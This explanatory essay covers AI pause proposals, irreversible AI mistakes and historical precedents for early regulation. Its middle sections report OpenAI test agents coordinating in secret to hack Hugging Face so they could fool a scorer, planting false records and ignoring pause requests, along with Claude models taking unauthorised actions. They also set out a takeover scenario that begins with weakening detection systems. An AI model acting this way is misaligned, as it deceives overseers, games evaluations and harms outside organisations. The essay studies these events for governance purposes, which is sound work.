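A fixed ceiling on compute becomes less effective as training methods improve. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the number of operations needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a model that needs 10²⁴ operations today would need about 1.2 × 10²² in four years, barely above the level at which monitoring begins. Sixteen chips could then train it in nine days instead of two years. Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the network design behind today's language models, cut the operations needed by a factor of about seven.

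They reply that this is why the agreement restricts research as well as compute. The head of the technical body could also lower the ceilings immediately for 30 days, after which both governments would have to approve the change. But if methods kept improving, inspectors would eventually have to monitor home computers, which Scher and colleagues consider morally undesirable and perhaps impossible.

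The agreement would let people keep running existing models, partly because in August 2025 Scher and colleagues saw no obvious sign that these models could do much to advance the creation of superintelligence. Companies have since begun using models to build their successors. A data centre could therefore do forbidden research without starting a training run, so ceilings designed for the technology of 2025 may already be insufficient. Scher and colleagues foresaw this danger and warned that a later agreement would need much more intrusive controls on how people use models.

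### What a halt would cost

Scher and colleagues concede that restricting research is "controversial and normally a bad idea". They would keep the limits narrow and not restrict work on particular applications, such as drug discovery. The boundary would still be hard to draw, because a biologist who finds a cheaper way to train a model of proteins may have found one that works for any model. The leading companies employ perhaps 5,000 researchers, but about 70,000 people attend the main AI conferences, and many of them would have to ask whether their work was still legal.

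Leaving existing chips in place also carries a risk, because a country that openly broke the agreement could use 100,000 H100s to complete a training run of 10²⁶ operations in about 12 days. If governments instead destroyed the chips and closed the factories that make them, a violator might need a decade or more to rebuild, but everyone would lose the AI services they use now. Scher and colleagues chose to keep the chips and rely on monitoring and enforcement.

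They also accept that a government could abuse the power to track chips and researchers. But they think the present course is worse, because a company that built an aligned superintelligence might leave between one and ten people in control of it.

The treaty's biggest drawback may be the delay. Scher and colleagues think a five-year pause might reduce the risk substantially but might not be long enough, and they want governments to be ready for a pause that lasts decades. Some developers hope to shorten the wait by having AI do the alignment research. Scher and colleagues call relying on this an irresponsible gamble, because people would first have to align or control the AI doing the research.

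Suppose the halt lasts 20 years and AI would otherwise have prevented a million deaths a year. Counting only people now alive, the halt saves more lives than it loses if it lowers the risk of extinction by more than about 0.24 percentage points. If AI would instead have prevented almost all of the world's 60 million deaths a year, the threshold rises to about 15 points, more than the entire 10% risk that Scher and colleagues start from. This second case is extreme, and medical AI would still be legal during the halt. But someone with very high hopes for AI in medicine could accept the 10% estimate and still oppose a 20-year halt.

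### Amodei's objection, and a shift in December

Medicine is one of Amodei's main reasons for opposing a halt. Wallstreetcn's *Anthropic CEO谈放缓AI研发* (2026) reports that in September he rejected a bill by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar to ban superintelligence because he could not accept losing the medical breakthroughs. In his November essay, Amodei called a halt infeasible and undesirable, partly because he believes people can build AI safely, and said Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. MIRI directly disagrees with him about whether people can build AI safely, and better evidence about alignment could change either side's mind.

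On 6 December, Amodei wrote that the United States should pause only as part of a global move that included China. He thought the chances of China joining were "very low", "but we should try", as AsiaOne's *Anthropic CEO says US should only pause AI development if China does* (2026) reported. *Anthropic CEO backs AI pause on one condition* (Betz, 2026) adds that the freeze would have to be verifiable. Amodei still doubts that a pause is feasible, but he no longer rejects every pause as undesirable.

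He also questioned whether such an agreement could last, and preferred broader measures to slow AI development worldwide, such as national regulation and chip export controls, according to EconoTimes' *Amodei Says AI Slowdown Needs Coordination Among Major Powers* (2026). The export controls could obstruct the pause. Under the MIRI draft, countries that join can normally buy AI chips from one another, as long as the technical body tracks the chips. China would gain access to chips that the United States now withholds, and this may be one of China's few strong reasons to sign.

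## Would a grave mistake give warning, and could it be undone?

A decades-long halt is much easier to defend if the first grave mistake would come without warning and leave nobody able to correct it. Whether it would do so depends on the kind of mistake. A company might release a model it should have withheld, or lose control of one. People might hand over so much of their work to AI that they can no longer take it back. Governments might create an authority to prevent these mistakes and then find that they cannot correct that authority.

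### Weights that nobody can recall

Nobody can take back published model weights, but the danger they pose may fade. Suppose a company publishes a model that is good at finding faults in software. Attackers can use it forever, but it becomes less useful to them as software companies use it to find and fix faults. The first few months are the most dangerous, and the company can reduce that danger by giving defenders access before it publishes. A model that helps someone design a biological virus is a more lasting threat, since a vaccine takes far longer to develop and distribute than a software update.

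Governments and companies can still limit what people do with a published model. Running a large model for many users takes a lot of chips, so cloud providers can refuse customers who use it for attacks. Hosting sites can remove it, which stops casual users but not determined ones. Firms that sell synthetic DNA can screen orders. These limits weaken as hardware gets cheaper.

Theft is different because a thief will often keep the weights private. Fewer people then have the model, but defenders cannot study it, and the developer may not know that anyone has taken it. Even if the police seize the thief's computers, nobody can prove that no other copy exists.

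Open weights have benefits too. In July 2026 AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Its staff tried to analyse the attack with commercial models, but the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because they could not tell an investigator from an attacker. As Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) explains, the staff instead used an open-weight model on their own machines. The company's chief executive, Clem Delangue, said AI safety needs "broad access to AI for every defender", according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). Hugging Face needed a capable model it could run itself. Developers could also meet that need by licensing weights to vetted security teams, although small companies might struggle to qualify.

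### The Hugging Face incident

The agents belonged to OpenAI, which was testing how well several of its models could break into software. OpenAI intended the agents to work alone and without internet access, and it used weaker safeguards than those on its public products. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), its models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the test, and some tasks may have had no solution.

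Agents stuck on these tasks discovered they could leave messages for one another in a shared store of software packages. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) counted about 1,200 agents that exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week. About 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face. Two of the investigators work for METR, which evaluates AI systems, and the third works for Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation.

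The agents had already found a way to produce the right answers without solving the tasks. But they believed an automated scorer would read the record of their work and reject answers they had got by cheating. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked so they could fool it. OpenAI's scorer made no such check, and the attack did not improve their results. Many agents recognised that the attack was outside their task, and some refused to take part. Even so, more than 90% of the 533 agents active on the message board during the main attack quickly joined in.

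OpenAI had several chances to notice earlier. The dates below come from its own account and from Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

| Date in 2026 | Warning or event | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | OpenAI staff saw an agent using a message board, and agents reaching the internet | The leaders who handled the July outage did not know about the board |
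| 27 June | A monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity | On-call staff let the test continue |
| 4–8 July | The agents' activity crashed the software store | OpenAI rebuilt it, which erased the messages, and resumed testing |
| 8 July | Agents set up a new message board | None |
| 11–13 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face | Hugging Face detected the intrusion and disclosed it on 16 July |
| 19–20 July | A tool flagged unusual activity in OpenAI's systems | OpenAI began stopping the tests and traced the attack to its own agents |

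The victim therefore noticed the attack before the company that caused it did. Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer on 17 July to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. OpenAI publicly accepted responsibility four days later.

The damage was limited. The agents ran code on 41 Hugging Face servers and downloaded four private code repositories, but Hugging Face found no tampering with its public models and datasets. The agents also read 956 stored secrets, such as access credentials, in OpenAI's own systems. Hugging Face rebuilt the affected machines and replaced the credentials. OpenAI isolated the weights of the model mainly responsible and paused some of its training, at what it called "significant cost and delays to frontier research". Alabama's attorney general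 subpoenaed the company.

Nobody at OpenAI stopped the attack on Hugging Face while it was at its height. Wijk and colleagues found that activity fell sharply from 12 July because many of the agents' runs had ended, including those of the main coordinators, and because the attack had revealed nothing useful about the scorer. Other agents went on to break into OpenAI's internal systems until the company began shutting down the tests a week later.

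These findings have limits. The three investigators spent six days at OpenAI and did not examine events after 13 July. OpenAI could remove confidential information from their report. They also had far too many records to read themselves, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. They could not rule out that it had misled them. About 7% of the agents' records contained false entries that the agents had planted while testing ways to fool the scorer.

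### Anthropic's incidents

Other companies have had less severe incidents. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which its Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security tests. Claude's instructions said it was in a simulation with no internet access, but the test environment was connected to the internet by mistake. Each case involved a single copy of Claude, which kept to the exercise and did not try to hide its actions. But when Anthropic altered one record to make it clearer that the systems were real, Claude Mythos 5 still attacked them.

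Anthropic's first search covered about 141,000 records and found three of the cases. The fourth dated from January, and the company found it only in August, while collecting records to share with METR. It then searched about 481 million records and found nothing else as serious.

Those tests were badly configured, but models have also overstepped when they were deliberately given internet access. In 9 of 43 test runs by Britain's AI Security Institute, Mythos 5 took unapproved actions that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

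Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published in October, covers milder behaviour. Claude exploited a simple software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, got around restrictions on data and used link-shortening services to evade limits on one of its tools. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. CBS News' *Philadelphia police say website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI* (2026) reported that the form was a false murder tip to the Philadelphia police, and that Anthropic told them about it on 7 October. Anthropic judged the real-world impact of these actions minimal and switched off live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

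*Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds* (Rijo, 2026) points out that the October report gives neither the number of incidents nor the share of runs in which they occurred. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether such behaviour is becoming rarer.

### Did people catch the errors in time?

This record is roughly what Wildavsky meant by resilience, and people who favour learning by trial and error can find much to like in it. Nobody was hurt, Hugging Face recovered, and the companies published detailed accounts of what had gone wrong. OpenAI found that adding the instructions and controls used in ChatGPT could make its models more than 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure. It also found that its current monitors would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in, although it had already improved some of its monitoring with hindsight. For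 the most severe alerts, staff must now pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. The White House Accord followed in September.

Amodei accepts that the economic damage was minimal but draws the opposite lesson, because he fears that a more capable swarm could be just as misaligned.

Ajeya Cotra, one of the three investigators, goes further. In a personal essay, Cotra (2026), in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, judges that the incident feels "more than 50% of the way" to an AI takeover, compared with the simpler cheating seen six months earlier. Cotra expects that by about the end of February 2027 agents will probably be capable of running a hidden operation inside an AI company. In the scenario that Cotra fears, they would then:

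1. weaken the systems meant to detect them
2. draw newer and more capable models into the group
3. gain control of the company as its staff handed more of the work to AI
4. seize power from governments and armies that had come to depend on the same systems

The percentage is an impression, and each step depends on people failing to notice or act. The real swarm was also far from perfectly organised, as its members disrupted one another's work and ignored requests to pause.

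But Cotra has good reason to doubt that the next warning will be as clear. The agents were trying to fool an automated scorer and made little effort to hide from people. Agents that wanted to deceive investigators could use some of the same techniques.

The incident is good evidence that people can correct errors of this kind, but weak evidence about stronger systems. Hugging Face detected the intrusion, and OpenAI could isolate the model because it controlled the weights. OpenAI could not have isolated a model whose weights were public, and it expects open models to reach similar capabilities soon.

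The missed warnings are also worrying. If the signals in May, June and early July had each had an independent 50% chance of stopping the tests, all three would have failed only one time in eight. More likely, all three failed because the people responding did not understand what the agents were doing. If so, extra alarms will help much less than better procedures for deciding what an alarm means and who has to act on it.

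### Slow lock-in

Some mistakes might give no warning. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that people could lose control of their societies even if no AI system ever attacked anyone. Economies and governments serve people, they argue, partly because voters and consumers have some direct control, and partly because institutions need people as workers, taxpayers and soldiers. A government that depends on taxes from its citizens' wages has a reason to keep them healthy, educated and fairly content.

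If AI can do this work better and more cheaply, that reason weakens. A company that refuses to replace its managers with AI may lose customers to one that does, and a country that keeps human officials may fall behind a rival. People would also find it harder to resist in one area as they lost influence in others. For example, companies that no longer needed workers could spend their profits on lobbying against the laws that protect them.

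Suppose taxes on work fall from 50% of a government's revenue to 5% over 30 years. The average drop is 1.5 percentage points a year, so no single budget looks like an emergency. Each step might be reversible at the time. But by the time most voters want to change course, they may not be able to strike effectively, and the government may not be able to function without the systems they object to.

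One reply is that people would notice and vote for change while their votes still counted. Democracies already tax companies that employ few people, and they could spread ownership of AI widely. If adoption is slow, as Narayanan and Kapoor expect, there would be time for this. But time helps only if people can agree on how much influence to keep, and a country that moves first may lose growth. One weakness of the theory as a basis for policy is that almost any increase in AI use can look like evidence for it.

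Lock-in could result from a deliberate decision as well as from gradual disempowerment. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman ask in *AGI and Lock-In* how long an institution could keep the same goals with the help of AGI. In the past, institutions changed because rulers died, their successors wanted something else, and officials or soldiers disobeyed. AI systems could remove each of these causes. An institution could store a detailed record of its founders' values in many places, use error correction to keep the copies identical, and have loyal AI systems interpret and enforce them. If one system started to drift from those values, the others could compare it with the original and replace it.

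They conclude that such an institution could probably pursue its goals for millions of years if most of the world's economic and military powers agreed to create it and gave it the means to defend itself. This conclusion is only about what is possible. It also assumes that developers have solved alignment well enough to make the AI systems loyal. Progress on alignment therefore reduces the risk of losing control to AI but makes this kind of lock-in easier.

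### An authority that nobody can correct

A global authority strong enough to stop a dangerous AI project might have much of the power that Finnveden and colleagues describe. One government or company could capture it and use inspections to hold back competitors. Or it could stay honest but keep enforcing rules, such as a fixed limit on training compute, long after advances in the technology had made them obsolete.

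People can correct an ordinary bad institution because they staff it, pay for it and can refuse to obey it. But an institution that controls the most powerful AI may not need anyone's cooperation. An inspectorate that owns no frontier models is therefore a much smaller risk than a consortium with a monopoly on building them. Governments would be wise to keep inspection and development separate, even if a combined body would be cheaper and better informed.

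Founders can also give an authority's powers an expiry date, known as a sunset clause, but renewal can become routine. The US Congress set expiry dates for 16 of the surveillance powers in the Patriot Act of 2001, then made 14 of them permanent in 2006.

The larger drawback is a loss of credibility. A country that expects a ban on training to end in five years may keep its engineers together and store chips for that day, and its rivals will then feel they have to do the same. A halt that runs for five years at a time needs three renewals to last 20 years. The chance of lasting that long is only about 51% if each renewal has an 80% chance of success, and about 86% if each has a 95% chance. Frequent expiry dates would therefore make it hard to sustain a halt for decades.

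With a review date, members have to re-examine a rule, but it stays in force unless they agree to change it. The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons has had both a fixed term and regular review conferences. Its initial term was 25 years, and in 1995 its members extended it indefinitely. The review conferences of 2015 and 2022 ended without an agreed final document, but the treaty's obligations continued. Staying in force without a new agreement makes the treaty more credible, but also makes a bad rule harder to remove.

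Dividing an authority's powers makes capture harder. One body could inspect, another set the limits and a third settle disputes, so a government that controlled one would not control them all. But each extra body can delay a decision, and a developer may doubt that the authority will act if several bodies have to agree first.

These remedies work best together. Inspection rights could continue indefinitely, since they do little harm if the danger turns out to be small and would take years to rebuild if they lapsed. Bans could expire unless members renewed them, on staggered dates so that they did not all lapse at once. This would make members' commitment to the bans somewhat less credible, but a country that started preparing for a ban to end would still have inspectors on its territory.

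### Evidence that would change minds

A long period without incidents could mean that companies had made their models safer, or that the models had become better at avoiding detection. To settle the argument, the two sides would need evidence that distinguishes between these explanations.

A company could test its monitors by having a separate team secretly instruct a few AI agents to misbehave, then measuring how many the monitors catch and how quickly. A run of successes should offer some reassurance, but even if monitors catch all 100 of 100 staged attempts, the true miss rate could still be as high as about 3%, at the usual 95% confidence level. At that rate, monitors would miss about 300 of 10,000 real attempts. Real agents might also find methods that the testers had not imagined.

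According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wants AI companies to log incidents systematically and examine the causes of the most serious ones in depth. Such logs would show how long companies take to notice a problem. At OpenAI, about seven weeks passed between the first sighting of the message board and the investigation that uncovered the attack, and Anthropic's January case took about seven months to find. If those times fell to minutes while models grew more capable, and outside investigators found nothing the companies had missed, the case for learning from errors would be much stronger.

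Supporters of trial and error should change their minds if investigators find that agents deliberately hid from people for weeks, or that a group of agents kept working after a company believed it had shut them down. An incident discovered only by accident would also be a reason to change their minds, even if it did no damage, because it would suggest that others had gone undetected.

The most useful evidence of slow lock-in would come from trying to reverse course. A government could test each year whether tax offices and hospitals can still operate for a week without their AI systems. If more of them fail each year, people are losing the ability to stop relying on AI, even if nothing has gone wrong. An AI authority could also be judged on whether it can reverse course. Its members would have more reason to trust it if it had at least once loosened a rule that the evidence no longer supported.

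## How well has acting in advance worked before?

AI has produced few serious incidents so far, so both supporters and opponents of early action also appeal to history. Biologists paused some genetic engineering in 1974, governments cut the gases that destroy ozone, and scientists are now trying to prevent a kind of organism that nobody can yet build. AI developers also have a short record of acting in advance. The useful questions in each case are what people knew when they acted, who acted, what people gave up and whether the fear proved right.

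### Recombinant DNA

In 1971 the American biochemist Paul Berg planned to put DNA from SV40, a virus that could cause uncontrolled growth in hamster cells, into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. A worried colleague telephoned him, and he later dropped the experiment (Cobb, 2025, *The Curious Incident of Crick in the Night-Time and Other Asilomar Enigmas*). In July 1974 Berg and other leading biologists published a letter asking scientists everywhere to stop two kinds of work with recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different organisms. *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* identifies these as giving bacteria new kinds of resistance genes and linking animal virus genes to plasmids, small loops of DNA that bacteria copy.

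The biologists had no evidence of harm and no firm way to estimate the risk. In February 1975 they met at Asilomar, a conference centre in California, and agreed to replace the pause with rules. *Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975) set out four levels of containment, matched to the estimated risk. The lowest required little more than laboratory coats and a ban on eating. The highest required air locks, showers and bacteria that could not survive outside the laboratory. A few experiments, such as cloning toxin genes, had to wait. The participants wanted the rules to be strictest at the start and to change as scientists learned more.

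The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) issued guidelines on this basis in June 1976. Its director, Fredrickson, wrote in *A History of the Recombinant DNA Guidelines in the United States* that within six months they clearly needed revision, but NIH had included no procedure for revising them. They barely changed for two and a half years, while members of Congress introduced 12 bills and opponents sued, in one case to block an experiment that would have measured the risk. Relaxed rules took effect in January 1979, with a procedure for further changes.

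LeRoy Walters, an ethicist who served on the NIH committee that oversaw the research, estimated in the foreword to Fredrickson's later memoir that all this set the field back by two or three years at most. *Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences* concludes that the concerns about dangerous new microbes "appear to have been greatly overstated". Walters still thought the caution was prudent given what people knew in 1975, which seems a fair defence of the original pause but a weaker one of the freeze that followed. Fredrickson admitted that the molecular biologists who wrote the rules had lacked advice from experts on infection, who knew that the laboratory strain of *E. coli* was unlikely to start an epidemic.

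Other groups were also missing from the Asilomar conference. *Report of the Organizing Committee of the Asilomar Conference*, by Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, lists 155 participants, including 21 from the news media, and explains that the organisers mainly invited people who did recombinant DNA research or could help assess its hazards. *CRISPR Democracy*, in Issues in Science and Technology, points out that nobody came from the developing world and that the meeting did not consider the deliberate release of modified organisms, which later caused bitter disputes over crops. Senator Edward Kennedy complained that the scientists were "making public policy. And they were making it in private."

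The most serious omission was biological weapons. One working group wanted an international treaty to prohibit the military use of modified microbes, but the organisers kept the subject off the agenda. Cobb notes that the Soviet Union had already started a weapons programme that used recombinant DNA. The meeting produced no rules against such weapons work, although it produced detailed rules against accidents that proved unlikely.

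### The ozone layer

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland worked out that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases then common in spray cans and refrigerators, would drift into the upper atmosphere, where sunlight would split them and release chlorine. Chlorine destroys ozone without being used up, so a single atom can destroy many thousands of ozone molecules. Nobody had yet observed any thinning of the ozone layer, which blocks ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer.

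The United States acted on the theory that CFCs damage the ozone layer and banned them in most spray cans in 1978, but other uses kept growing. In March 1985 governments signed a convention that committed them to research and cooperation but not to any cuts in CFCs. Two months later, three British scientists reported that springtime ozone over their Antarctic station had fallen by about a third. No one had predicted a hole there. A NASA satellite had recorded the same low values, but the software that processed its data had flagged them as probable errors.

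In September 1987 governments agreed the Montreal Protocol, which required industrial countries to halve their use of CFCs by 1999. Scientists confirmed that CFCs were causing the ozone hole only in the following months, and in 1990 the parties decided to phase CFCs out completely. A 1997 study for the Canadian government estimated that the protocol would cost about $235 billion worldwide by 2060, roughly half the value of its benefits to fishing, farming and materials. Those benefits did not include any gains to health.

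Molina and Rowland's 1974 warning about CFCs was right, but the Montreal Protocol is only partly an example of foresight. The warning gave governments a theory, a research community and some early national bans, but they agreed to binding international cuts only after the damage was visible. That was soon enough because the damage was reversible. CFCs break down over decades, and sunlight keeps making new ozone. Scientists expect the layer over Antarctica to return to its 1980 state in about 2066. Luck also helped. Paul Crutzen, who shared a Nobel Prize with Molina and Rowland, later pointed out that if industry had happened to choose similar compounds of bromine, which destroys ozone far more efficiently, severe holes might have opened everywhere in the 1970s, before anyone understood the chemistry.

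Unlike the NIH guidelines, the protocol also had a procedure for reviewing the evidence and tightening limits that bind every party. Expert panels review the evidence at least every four years. If the parties cannot reach consensus, a two-thirds majority that includes most developing countries and most other countries can tighten the limits on any listed chemical. The change binds every party six months later, without new ratification. A treaty on AI could use the same method to revise a threshold for training compute. Companies would be less willing to cooperate, though, because CFC makers could sell substitutes, while a developer that has to stop short of a certain capability has no equivalent product to offer.

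### Mirror life

Many biological molecules can exist in two mirror-image forms, like a pair of hands. Living things build their proteins almost entirely from left-handed amino acids and their DNA from right-handed sugars. A mirror bacterium would reverse both. Nobody can make one yet, and *Mirror life at the crossroads* reports an estimate that doing so could take 10 to 30 years.

Some biologists once thought mirror life would be unusually safe. *From mRNA stabilisation to mirror life* describes an earlier proposal by Ed Regis and the geneticist George Church, who expected that mirror life would not interact with other life. In December 2024, Church was one of 38 scientists who warned in *Science* that this same property could make mirror bacteria dangerous (Adamala, Agashe and colleagues, 2024, *Confronting risks of mirror life*). The group included specialists in fields such as immunology,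 ecology and synthetic biology. If mirror bacteria do not interact normally with other life, immune systems may fail to stop them and natural predators may be unable to control them. They could then spread through people, animals and plants. According to the J. Craig Venter Institute (JCVI), several of the signatories had hoped to create mirror bacteria one day.

The group wanted nobody to create mirror organisms, "even those with engineered biocontainment measures", without compelling evidence that they would be safe (paper quoted in Common Dreams). This is stricter than Asilomar, which relied on containment. The scientists also asked funders not to support the work, and a new non-profit, the Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund, has organised international meetings on it. *Circularly polarized luminescence as a contingency assay for 'mirror life' bio-hazards* (MacKenzie, Black and Pal, 2026) lists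 other responses. Germany's biological safety commission endorsed the recommendations in September 2025. In February 2026 a Chinese arms control association and a US non-profit jointly called for international safeguards, and in March the UN Secretary-General's scientific advisers published a briefing.

These steps are not a binding ban, and Ireland (2026), in *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'*, reports that prevention is proving difficult despite wide agreement. Mirror-image molecules could make useful medicines, so scientists have to decide how far research on them can go before it makes a whole mirror organism easy to build. Rigouts and Becker (2026), in *The promise and peril of mirror bacteria*, also want people to consider the potential benefits of the bacteria themselves, such as more stable drugs and long-term data storage. Some of the warning's signatories argued in Think Global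 Health that scientists' self-restraint is not enough without policy.

Holding back from making mirror bacteria has required little sacrifice so far because nobody has made them yet. No company's revenue depends on them, and the scientists who might have built them helped to write the warning. Neither is true of frontier AI. Nobody knows whether the fear of mirror bacteria is right, and a UK government meeting on the subject concluded that many of the risks will remain unclear "unless it comes into being", so if prevention succeeds, sceptics will always be able to say it was unnecessary.

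### GPT-2 and the pause letter

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion weights, but published only a version less than a tenth that size because it worried that people would use the full model to mass-produce fake news, spam and impersonations. Over nine months it released larger versions in stages while outside researchers studied the risks. It published the full model in November, having found no strong evidence of misuse. By then two researchers from Brown University had already published their own replica, which they estimated cost about $50,000 in computing.

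OpenAI's delay in releasing GPT-2 kept the full model from researchers for nine months, and critics accused the company of seeking publicity. The fear of misuse was wrong about GPT-2, though criminals now use much stronger models. A company acting alone could delay others only until somebody copied its work, which in this case took about six months. The episode let OpenAI practise staged release on a model where mistakes mattered little, but it also gave sceptics a false alarm to cite when developers warned about later models.

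The Future of Life Institute's open letter of March 2023 called on every laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories refused. More than 30,000 people signed it, including Yoshua Bengio and Elon Musk. No leading laboratory stopped, so the letter placed almost no burden on developers, and the effects of such a pause remain untested.

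Amodei objects that the models of 2023 were too weak to learn much from, and compares studying them to studying human psychology through "experiments on bacteria". His objection is persuasive about laboratory research, but the letter also asked for new regulators, independent audits and the tracking of large stocks of computing power. Governments could have begun all of this work without better models. These measures take years to build, so six months would not have been enough to finish them, but an early start would have left more trained evaluators for the companies that now need them.

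### What forecasters expected of AI

Acting at the right moment requires some idea of what is coming. In 2022, 169 people took part in a forecasting tournament. Some were experts on particular risks, and others were "superforecasters", who have unusually accurate records of predicting world events. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scored their forecasts on the 38 of 172 questions that had answers by 2025. Both groups had expected AI to progress much more slowly than it did. The table gives the probabilities they assigned to what AI systems went on to achieve.

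| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (questions on many academic subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

An event with a 10% chance should happen one time in ten, so a single surprise proves little. If the four results had been independent, the superforecasters' figures would imply a chance of about 1 in 32,000 that all four would happen, and the experts' figures about 1 in 500. But the same advances in language models lay behind all four, so the forecasters made one large mistake about the speed of AI in general rather than four separate ones.

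The experts expected more progress than the superforecasters in both AI and climate technology, which made them more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate technology, where both groups expected too much. The experts predicted that machines would capture 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and the superforecasters predicted 0.32 million. The true figure was 0.01 million. Across all the questions, the two groups were almost equally accurate, and individual forecasters failed to beat a formula that just extended the current trend.

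The people who answered these short-term questions most accurately were about as worried about extinction as the others. A good short-term record therefore cannot settle whether to believe Yudkowsky or Narayanan and Kapoor about the long-term danger.

In a later panel run by the same institute, both experts and superforecasters rated AI's likely impact by 2040 higher than they had nine months before (Forecasting Research Institute, *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, 2026). The superforecasters raised their ratings more, but they still expect slightly less impact than the experts do. However, assuming that AI able to outperform top professionals in every mainly non-physical job arrives this century, the superforecasters' median date for it is 2047, compared with 2050 for the experts.

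Expert forecasts may still underestimate the pace of AI progress. When the survey opened on 20 April 2026, the best model could complete software tasks that take a person 1.5 hours, with an 80% success rate. The median expert expected that figure to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On 8 May, a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model reached 3.1 hours, so more than four-fifths of the expected rise had come within three weeks.

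Forecasters can also err in the other direction. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines* notes that researchers at the AI Futures Project, who had published a well-known scenario of very rapid progress, moved their predicted dates later during 2025. Early in 2026 they moved them earlier again. In the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for AI that a company would value above all its human software engineers moved from late 2029 to mid-2028.

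With errors of this size, a law that takes effect on a fixed date could come years too early or too late. A rule that applies once a model passes a measured level of capability removes the need to guess the date. But a regulator may have only weeks between the first sign that a model is approaching that level and the model passing it, so the staff, tests and legal powers have to be in place beforehand.

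### The precautions nobody remembers

These cases are a poor guide to how often early action works, because people remember them for being dramatic. Suppose governments take 100 precautions, 20 of them against real dangers. If people remember 15 of those 20 but only 8 of the 80 needless ones, about 65% of the precautions they remember will have been justified, compared with 20% of all those taken. People are also more likely to remember an ignored warning if disaster followed, as with asbestos, than if no harm did.

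People remember needless precautions mainly when they cause a scandal. In 1976, the US government vaccinated more than 40 million people against a swine flu pandemic that never came. It stopped the program after some of them developed a rare disorder that can cause paralysis. A rule that only delayed a useful product by two years would not be remembered this way, because the people who would have benefited rarely know it.

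In a 2013 report by the European Environment Agency, Steffen Foss Hansen and Joel Tickner, who defend precaution, examined 88 cases that critics had described as false alarms and judged that only four, including the swine flu programme, really were. Many of the rest involved real risks, and in others the evidence was still unsettled. These findings are a good reason to distrust the critics' examples, but we can't use them to estimate how often precautions are needless, because the list contains only cases that somebody had noticed and complained about.

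It can also be hard to tell whether a precaution worked, because preventing a disaster looks much the same as never having been in danger. Ozone is an exception because scientists could measure the chlorine, observe the hole and calculate what would have happened without the Montreal Protocol. Nobody can yet make a similar calculation for an AI model that a company decided not to release.

Governments could make it easier to judge later whether acting early worked by keeping records from the start. NIH published more than 4,000 pages of documents on its guidelines, which is one reason historians can still argue about them in detail. A regulator that blocks an AI model could publish what it expects the model would do if released, then check that prediction when another developer releases a similarly capable model.

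## Can rival states agree, and check each other?

If the United States and China ever agree to limit frontier AI, each will need a way to find out whether the other is complying. Scientists can check compliance with the Montreal Protocol by measuring gases in the air, which no government can block. In 2018 they noticed that one banned CFC was disappearing more slowly than it should, and a year later they traced much of the extra gas to eastern China. A secret AI training run leaves no such trace in the air, so an AI agreement would need another kind of check. Two earlier attempts to control terrible weapons failed largely because rivals could not agree on how to check each other, or did not try.

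### The Baruch Plan

In June 1946 the American financier Bernard Baruch presented the United Nations with a plan for international control of atomic energy. A new authority would own or manage every dangerous atomic activity, starting with the uranium mines, and would license and inspect the rest. States that broke the rules would face punishment that no Security Council member could veto. The United States, then the only country with atomic bombs, would stop making them and give up its stock, but only once the system was working.

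The Soviet Union wanted the opposite order. Its delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed that states first ban and destroy atomic weapons and then work out the controls. He also wanted to keep the veto. Each order put the risk on one side. Under the American plan, the Soviet Union would have opened its territory to inspectors and abandoned its own bomb project while the United States still had bombs. The Soviet plan required the United States to destroy its bombs with no means of checking whether the Soviet Union was building any, which it was. The UN's atomic commission approved the American plan in December 1946 by ten votes to none, but the Soviet Union, which abstained along with Poland, could block it in the Security Council. The talks dragged on without result, and the Soviet Union tested a bomb in August 1949.

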